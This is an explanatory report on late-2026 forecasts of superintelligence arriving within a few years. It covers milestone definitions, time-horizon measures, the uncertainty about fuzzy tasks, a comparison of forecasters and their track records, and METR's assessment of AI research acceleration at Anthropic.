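# Will superintelligence arrive within two to three years? Short forecasts and the uncertainty about fuzzy tasks

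## What do "superintelligence" and "fuzzy task" mean in these forecasts?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but in late 2026 several prominent forecasters moved their dates for it, or for milestones on the way to it, to between 2027 and 2030. Their main reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. If that continues, it could become recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The main doubt about the new dates concerns fuzzy tasks, which are tasks whose results are slow, expensive or contentious to judge. One fuzzy task is deciding which research is worth doing, and models may stay weak at it long after they master programming.

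### The milestones

Forecasters used to give dates mostly for "AGI", artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI that can do almost everything. Because people define AGI so differently, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by a small research group, largely replaces the term with a sequence of more exact milestones. Other forecasters have adopted several of them.

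| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the group's model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | AIs alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, are as productive as its human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Passes the AC test and, on 1% of the computing power, matches the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
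| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Superintelligence | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

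Research taste, in the SAR test, is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and at reading their results.

The definitions of AC and SAR compare AI working alone with humans working alone, so humans could still be contributing a lot when a company reaches either one. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives probabilities for two conditions that differ in a similar way ("SWE" means software engineering). It gives a 30% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading AI company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. It gives a 26% chance of the stricter condition, that firing them would slow the work by only about 5%.

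AC and SAR also concern only the work of an AI company. A SAR could be a mediocre lawyer, whereas TED-AI has to match the top lawyers and nearly everyone else. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to close that gap. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects developers with a SAR to use it to reach TED-AI or superintelligence quickly. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, getting from SAR to superintelligence sometimes took months, and sometimes progress stalled until computing power had grown further.

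So two people who both say "2028" may be predicting very different things, even if both use the word "superintelligence". Mowshowitz uses it for AI that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks. In the table above these are SAR and TED-AI, both short of superintelligence. Hammond sets a lower bar in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, where the term covers persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts "along multiple dimensions". Some 2026 systems arguably pass that test already. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI", with roughly Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to test. Other people give a date for when human decisions stop mattering to the outcome, or for the first large effect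 on the physical world, rather than for a capability.

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task. The median was 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

### What a date means

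A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. It is usually later than the single most likely year, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could be many decades away. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The difference between the median and the most likely year caused confusion about the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

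Subtracting one median from another is also misleading, because each milestone has some chance of taking very long and those chances compound. Redwood Research's medians for AI outweighing humans in AI research and for TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart. But its median for the time between the two milestones is about 1.75 years, provided the earlier one comes before 2035.

Some forecasters instead give a probability by a fixed date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Someone at 65% has a median before 2028 and someone at 35% has a later one, but both should prepare for much the same world. Headlines that report only medians exaggerate their disagreement.

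That forecast also assumes that companies and governments will not substantially and deliberately slow development, though the forecasters want them to. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include the chance of a slowdown. If the chance of reaching the milestone by a given date without a slowdown is 50%, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Redwood Research uses a different condition, mostly leaving out aggressive policy responses but counting ordinary regulatory obstacles.

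### Training, time horizons and speed

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and picks up broad knowledge in the process. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This requires a way to score attempts, which is why it matters so much to this debate whether a task's results can be checked.

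The best-known yardstick of progress is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The estimates come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*; METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then sets an AI agent the same tasks. The agent's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

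p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, and the AI is usually much faster. A manager still can't safely give the AI every task under two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Because the tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program, the measure is most informative about checkable work.

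This report uses two measures of speed. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people doing research. Pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to a stated past period, so 2x means two years of past progress in one year. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x pace matters much more than a 1.7x uplift. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and making staff more productive does not by itself add any.

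### From proofs to company strategy

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, calls a task verifiable if people can quickly and accurately check whether the answer is correct, and treats verifiability as a matter of degree. Five examples show the range.

A machine-checked proof is at the least fuzzy end of the range. The author writes it in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant and judge whether it was worth proving.

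Code with tests comes next. The tests run quickly, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. When Redwood Research set AIs to work on very large, easily checked software projects, the AIs did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, but the code quality was low.

A legal memo has no test suite, but another lawyer can read it in an afternoon and spot a misread statute. Two lawyers would probably agree about that error, but they may well disagree about whether the advice was too cautious.

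Even specialists often disagree about which research project to choose. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, and estimated how often two researchers would prefer the same proposal from a pair. Agreement was 53% before any discussion, compared with 50% by chance. It was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing their disagreements. The final benchmark keeps only 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores, on which agreement is about 77%. It therefore tests models on choices where experts can agree, which may not be the choices that matter most.

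Company strategy is among the fuzziest tasks. Its results take years to appear and also depend on luck and competitors, and nobody can rerun those years with a different plan.

These steps are probably not evenly spaced. Redwood Research separates tasks that an AI can easily check for itself as it works, tasks that only the developer can easily check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. It thinks the big drop in AI performance comes between the first and second kinds, because an AI that cannot easily check its work can no longer recover from mistakes by trying again.

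### Four things the word "fuzzy" bundles together

**No agreed standard.** Competent judges look at the same work and rank it differently, as the researchers scoring proposals did.

A task can have a clear standard for success but **slow or costly feedback**. For example, researchers can measure whether a change makes a full-scale training run more efficient, but doing so may require an expensive run.

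**An unclear goal.** Here people do not know exactly what they want, so they aim for a substitute. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is near, points out that gains in researchers' productivity are obvious at once, while scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people end up optimising for productivity instead. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and humans to keep the work in between that is hard to formalise.

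Real jobs have **messy surroundings**, because they depend on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and other people. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. But a messy task can still have a result that is easy to check. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, though anyone can check whether the coffee was made.

Failure at the coffee task is not evidence that models struggle with contested standards. Similarly, a good score at predicting which short written proposals experts prefer would be little evidence that a model could steer a year-long project whose results arrive slowly. Redwood Research treats the need for new ideas as another separate dimension. A mathematical problem can require a very original idea even if a computer can check the answer.

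### A lower level or a slower rate

AI can be worse at fuzzy tasks without improving at them more slowly, and Todd argues that sceptics of imminent superintelligence confuse the two. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November, which is still low but a fast improvement. METR likewise found similar exponential trends in different domains, though the absolute time horizons were very different.

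The rate matters more because the lag grows if fuzzy work improves more slowly than coding. Suppose the time horizon for some fuzzy kind of work is a sixteenth of the horizon for coding. If both double every four months, the fuzzy work is four doublings behind, and the lag stays at 16 months. If the fuzzy horizon doubles only every eight months, coding still reaches 64 times its present horizon in two years, but the fuzzy work needs ten doublings, or 80 months, to reach the same point. The lag is then more than four and a half years.

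A single test result can show a model's level of ability, but not how fast it is improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs in Baig and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 77% for the researchers. Some on the sceptical side do make claims about rates. Redwood Research judged in early 2026 that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tested how such a difference could affect a forecast. If one hard-to-measure part of research taste improves at a sixth of the speed that the AI Futures Project assumes, the forecast arrival of TED-AI moves from June 2027 to February 2029.

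## Who expects superintelligence by 2029, and who does not?

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters said that superintelligence, or AI nearly that capable, could arrive within about a year. When a large panel of experts answered a similar question that spring, their median answer was 2050. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, but most of it is real disagreement.

### The forecasts

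Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, whose most bullish forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo. Paul Christiano gave a similarly early date in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but the forecast was personal.

The interviewer, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, had only just come to believe in short timelines. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. He had been a prominent doubter. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls spending a year and a half arguing that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities.

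Several forecasts in the table below are for the automation of AI research. They come from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 455* (2026); Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research; the researcher Ajeya Cotra; and Thomas Kwa of METR, who built a deliberately simple model.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects superintelligence to take longer, and discussed the question with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The panel with the 2050 median appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

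| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 10 Nov 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Same | 10 Nov 2026 |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown | 16 Nov 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown | 27 Nov 2026 |
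| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | – | 13 Nov 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close by end of 2028 | No slowdown, for the 2028 part | 18 Nov 2026 |
| Clark | AI that can train its own successor unaided | Over 60% by end of 2028 | – | 2026 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | AI contributes more than humans to AI research | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | No aggressive policy response | March 2026 |
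| Cotra, cited by Redwood Research | Roughly the same | Median early 2030 | – | Early 2026 |
| Kwa, METR | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | – | Feb 2026 |
| Erdil, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – | 27 Nov 2026 |
| Erdil, to Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 | – | 27 Nov 2026 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | If it happens before 2100 | Apr–May 2026 |
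| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | Median 2047 | Same | Apr–May 2026 |

Greenblatt's figures may be out of date, because they came eight months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which changed many of the other forecasts. They were also unstable at the time. Greenblatt reported moving towards longer timelines in the preceding week just from thinking more about the question.

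Some sceptics don't give a date. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. On that view, a SAR arriving in 2027 would matter much less than the forecasters in the table suppose.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Different definitions explain quite a lot of the disagreement among the November forecasters. Christiano's one in three is at least as bold as the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% range, because it is for AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which is a higher bar than TED-AI, and its deadline is about six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project use the same milestone, SAR, and their forecasts for it are close, with one a bit below even odds and the other a bit above.

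Erdil and Kokotajlo were also answering the same question, so their disagreement is real. It is mostly about whether AI could keep improving itself very fast on a fixed stock of chips, known as a software-only singularity. Erdil puts the probability of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If it doesn't happen, Erdil expects much slower progress, which is why Erdil's median for full automation is as late as 2040. (Full automation probably also includes physical work, which TED-AI does not.) Their medians are more than a decade apart, but their probabilities for 2029 differ by only about 30 percentage points, and both told Patel that they didn't consider this a huge difference. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human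 speed.

The expert panel's forecast is harder to explain away. Its milestone is stricter than TED-AI in some ways, because the AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and convince most of the panel that it qualifies. These requirements might add a few years. But the AI only has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, not the top expert. If the panel shared the AI Futures Project's view of the technology, its date should be around 2030.

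The experts are also less bullish than the 2050 figure suggests, because it assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts put 25% on arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so their unconditional median falls between 2050 and 2065. Erdil, the sceptic in the podcast, gives about the same probability to arrival before 2029 as the panel gives to arrival before 2039.

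The panel answered six months before the November forecasts, and Patel's view changed completely over a similar period. But between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the impact the experts expected AI to have by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

The agreement among the November forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all reacting to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project and is the first piece of evidence in Patel's essay, and Mowshowitz was writing about people's responses to it. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working on significant parts of the essay. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these forecasts will be wrong together.

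### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

When work on *AI 2027* began in summer 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement, was 2027. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast.

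Over the rest of 2025, the dates got later. Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2031 in April, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. He moved it in July because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and in November because of the first results of a new model. When the group published the new model in December, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032.

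The forecasts then started to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and their TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier. This was partly because METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what an Automated Coder would require. He had thought it would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but cut that to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

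In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Less than three months later, the group's range for the same event was 35–65%.

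These forecasts are not strictly comparable. In August the group decided to assume in all its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns from other causes, but some forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The headline milestone also changed, from the Automated Coder in the earlier updates to SAR in November.

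### What the swings say about reliability

Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence is surprising, as it was here. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's November estimate suggests. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to trust the model less, and the group could not reach strong conclusions about where it had gone wrong.

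Probability theory offers a rough test of whether a forecaster changes their mind too much. If a forecaster starts at probability p and always updates correctly, the squares of all the changes in the forecast, including the last jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from Kokotajlo's 23%, that is 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18. A rise from 23% to 35% would add only 0.014 to the sum, but a rise to 65% would add 0.42², or about 0.18, before the final jump. So if Kokotajlo's own figure is near the top of the November range, the forecast has already moved as much as a good forecaster's would, on average, by the time the answer is known. That wouldn't prove overreaction, since even a perfect forecaster will sometimes move more than the average.

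The change of direction is more troubling, because AI progress did not reverse. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks. Since September 2024 the index has risen two to three times faster than before, with no obvious break. GPT-5, which many people considered a flop, was exactly on trend. Yet opinion went from gloomy in October 2025 to excited by December.

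Greenblatt's forecasts also fell and then recovered. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the beginning of 2029. After GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that automation within three years now seemed roughly half as likely. By early 2026 Greenblatt's estimate for the beginning of 2029 was about 15%, and it later rose to about 26%.

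Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should have made many of their November updates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast they were progressing. If he is right, forecasters gave too little weight to the companies' own accounts, then updated all at once when an outside body confirmed them.

Some of the movement came from correcting mistakes rather than from developments in AI. The group had originally illustrated *AI 2027* with a time-horizon curve that contained an error, and until 2026 its model left out the time needed to retrain AIs with newly discovered methods, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely. In April 2025 the model put a superhuman coder at December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for unknown problems like these. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to correct. By November,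 though, Lifland expected a SAR, which has to be good at research as well as coding, in 2027. If that is right, the model's December 2028 date was already too late, and Lifland's adjustment to 2030 made the forecast less accurate.

For anyone using these forecasts, the width of the range therefore matters more than the median. Lifland's December 2025 range for an Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which is so wide that it seems to predict little. The range was still the only part of his forecast that did not need revising, although the November view is near its early end.

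### How well have forecasters done so far?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Things they said would happen within six months generally took six to 18 months.

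Some of the misses were very large. Many of the forecasts came from the same expert panel, including Todd's, which were usually more bullish than average. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported another striking miss, from an earlier tournament run in 2022, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
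| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths benchmark, at end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April |
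| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers in December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Even forecasts made well after December 2024 were far too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

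Forecasters were much more accurate about the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

The results were different for *AI 2027*, which had predicted unusually fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly ahead of the scenario. The overall grade depends a good deal on the method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, or 84% using the median.

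At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two thought this period would fall a little later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, progress had reached only 17% of the prediction. The reply was that revenue, a test of real usefulness, had since overtaken the scenario. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, while *AI 2027* had predicted $38 billion for the leading company.

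The research speed-up has since gone from the scenario's weakest point to its strongest. In August the group rated it as far behind the other measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that it was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Some of that change may be a real increase, but some probably comes from measuring differently, because the earlier figures were the group's own estimates and the later one rests on METR's work inside a single company.

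### Do past underestimates justify shorter dates now?

Past underestimates of AI progress justify somewhat shorter dates than the expert panel's, but they do little to support 2027 in particular. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should correct for it, and the panel may not have corrected enough. In spring 2026, its median member expected the 80% time horizon to reach about 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts who underestimate progress this much over eight months could easily underestimate it over the next 20 years.

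But forecasters who already assume the fast trend, as the AI Futures Project does, shouldn't move their dates earlier again just because other people underestimated progress. Todd attributes the early misses to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might fade, and to misjudging how benchmark scores grow, since going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and the later forecasts were more accurate.

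The forecasts that can already be scored are also a biased sample. If a breakthrough predicted for 2040 happened in 2026, the forecast was proved wrong that year, but if one predicted for 2027 takes until 2040, the forecast won't be proved wrong until the end of 2027. At any given moment, the known errors about distant events therefore include too many underestimates of AI progress. Questions with a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, don't have this problem, and people underestimated AI on those too.

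The largest misses were also nearly all about checkable tasks. For example, Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary work inside AI companies, it was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Given this record, forecasters should expect more surprises in mathematics and programming, but it gives them much less reason to expect surprises in research taste, which a SAR also needs.

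Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" for early 2027, which will be the next large test of the company leaders' record. Redwood Research expected that prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Under Todd's rule of thumb, something promised in six months takes six to 18 months, so something promised in a year would take one to three years. Todd based the rule on short-range claims, however, and nobody knows whether it holds for bigger ones.

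## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had until a year earlier, and AI was probably a large part of the reason. This is the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which in November led many forecasters to change their predicted dates. The assessment covers only well-specified tasks at one company, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret.

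### What METR had access to

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR statement that Anthropic also gave the team data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. The team also saw staffing figures and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

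The team compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Their best guess was that recent progress was about 2x as fast, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

### How METR estimated the pace

The public part of the estimate uses AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average of benchmark scores wouldn't work, because different models have taken different benchmarks. Instead, the method estimates a capability, C, for every model and a difficulty, D, for every benchmark, using a curve of roughly this form:

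score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A new model doesn't need to be tested on the old, easy benchmarks, because its results on harder ones place it on the same scale.

The pace is then the recent slope divided by the earlier one. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The recent slope is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15.

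That confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x instead of 1.9x, and METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make 1.9x too high, or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could make 1.4x too low.

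It also matters whether Anthropic sped up or just made one big jump. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far ahead of its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, discusses extra computing power and tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks as possible explanations. Such a jump might not happen again. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. However, the unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because their scores kept climbing quickly afterwards. A mixture of the two is also possible, since dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a 1.63x pace fits the data quite well.

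The 1.9x figure also depends on the choice of baseline. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up earlier, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch's index, that change came around September 2024, six months into METR's 19-month baseline. If Anthropic's models improved half as fast in those six months as in the following 13, the baseline is about 16% slower than Anthropic's pace just before October 2025. Measured against that later pace, the speedup is about 1.6x.

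| Analysis | Pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay, with a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

Nearly all of these figures are well above 1x, so the acceleration was probably real. They are much weaker evidence that it was 2x rather than, say, 1.5x. To judge that, outsiders have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see themselves.

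### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR had the figures on the computing power Anthropic used to train its models, and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration. Developers have been increasing training computing power for years, so the earlier pace already includes the effect. Computing power could explain an acceleration only if it had started growing faster than before.

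METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first acceleration, in late 2025. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

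Most of the speed-up must have come from people getting more done with AI's help, since AI was mostly not doing this research alone. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The main objection to the 80% figure concerns a different use of computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, and METR's public text rules out only training as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

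software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They can prepare K times as many experiments, so the company has good reason to give them K times the computing power. If it does, software progress becomes K times as fast, since 0.55 and 0.45 add up to one. On a logarithmic scale, AI's help accounts for only 55% of that gain, and the extra computing power accounts for the other 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra experiments, leaving 20% unexplained. The interviews give the argument some support. One Anthropic researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

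The calculation assumes that computing power costs the same however much Anthropic uses, but to use more, the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would get back to 80% only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of the amount used. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders can't tell how much of that went to experiments.

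Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may still be the underlying cause of the acceleration, because Anthropic added the chips when AI made them more useful. How much of the acceleration comes from experiments matters more for what happens next, because that part can continue only while Anthropic keeps finding more computing power to run them.

### The secret evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of topics it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR reports finding no significant bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted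 the analysis behind this finding.

Publishing all the evidence might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also very uncertain how to combine it.

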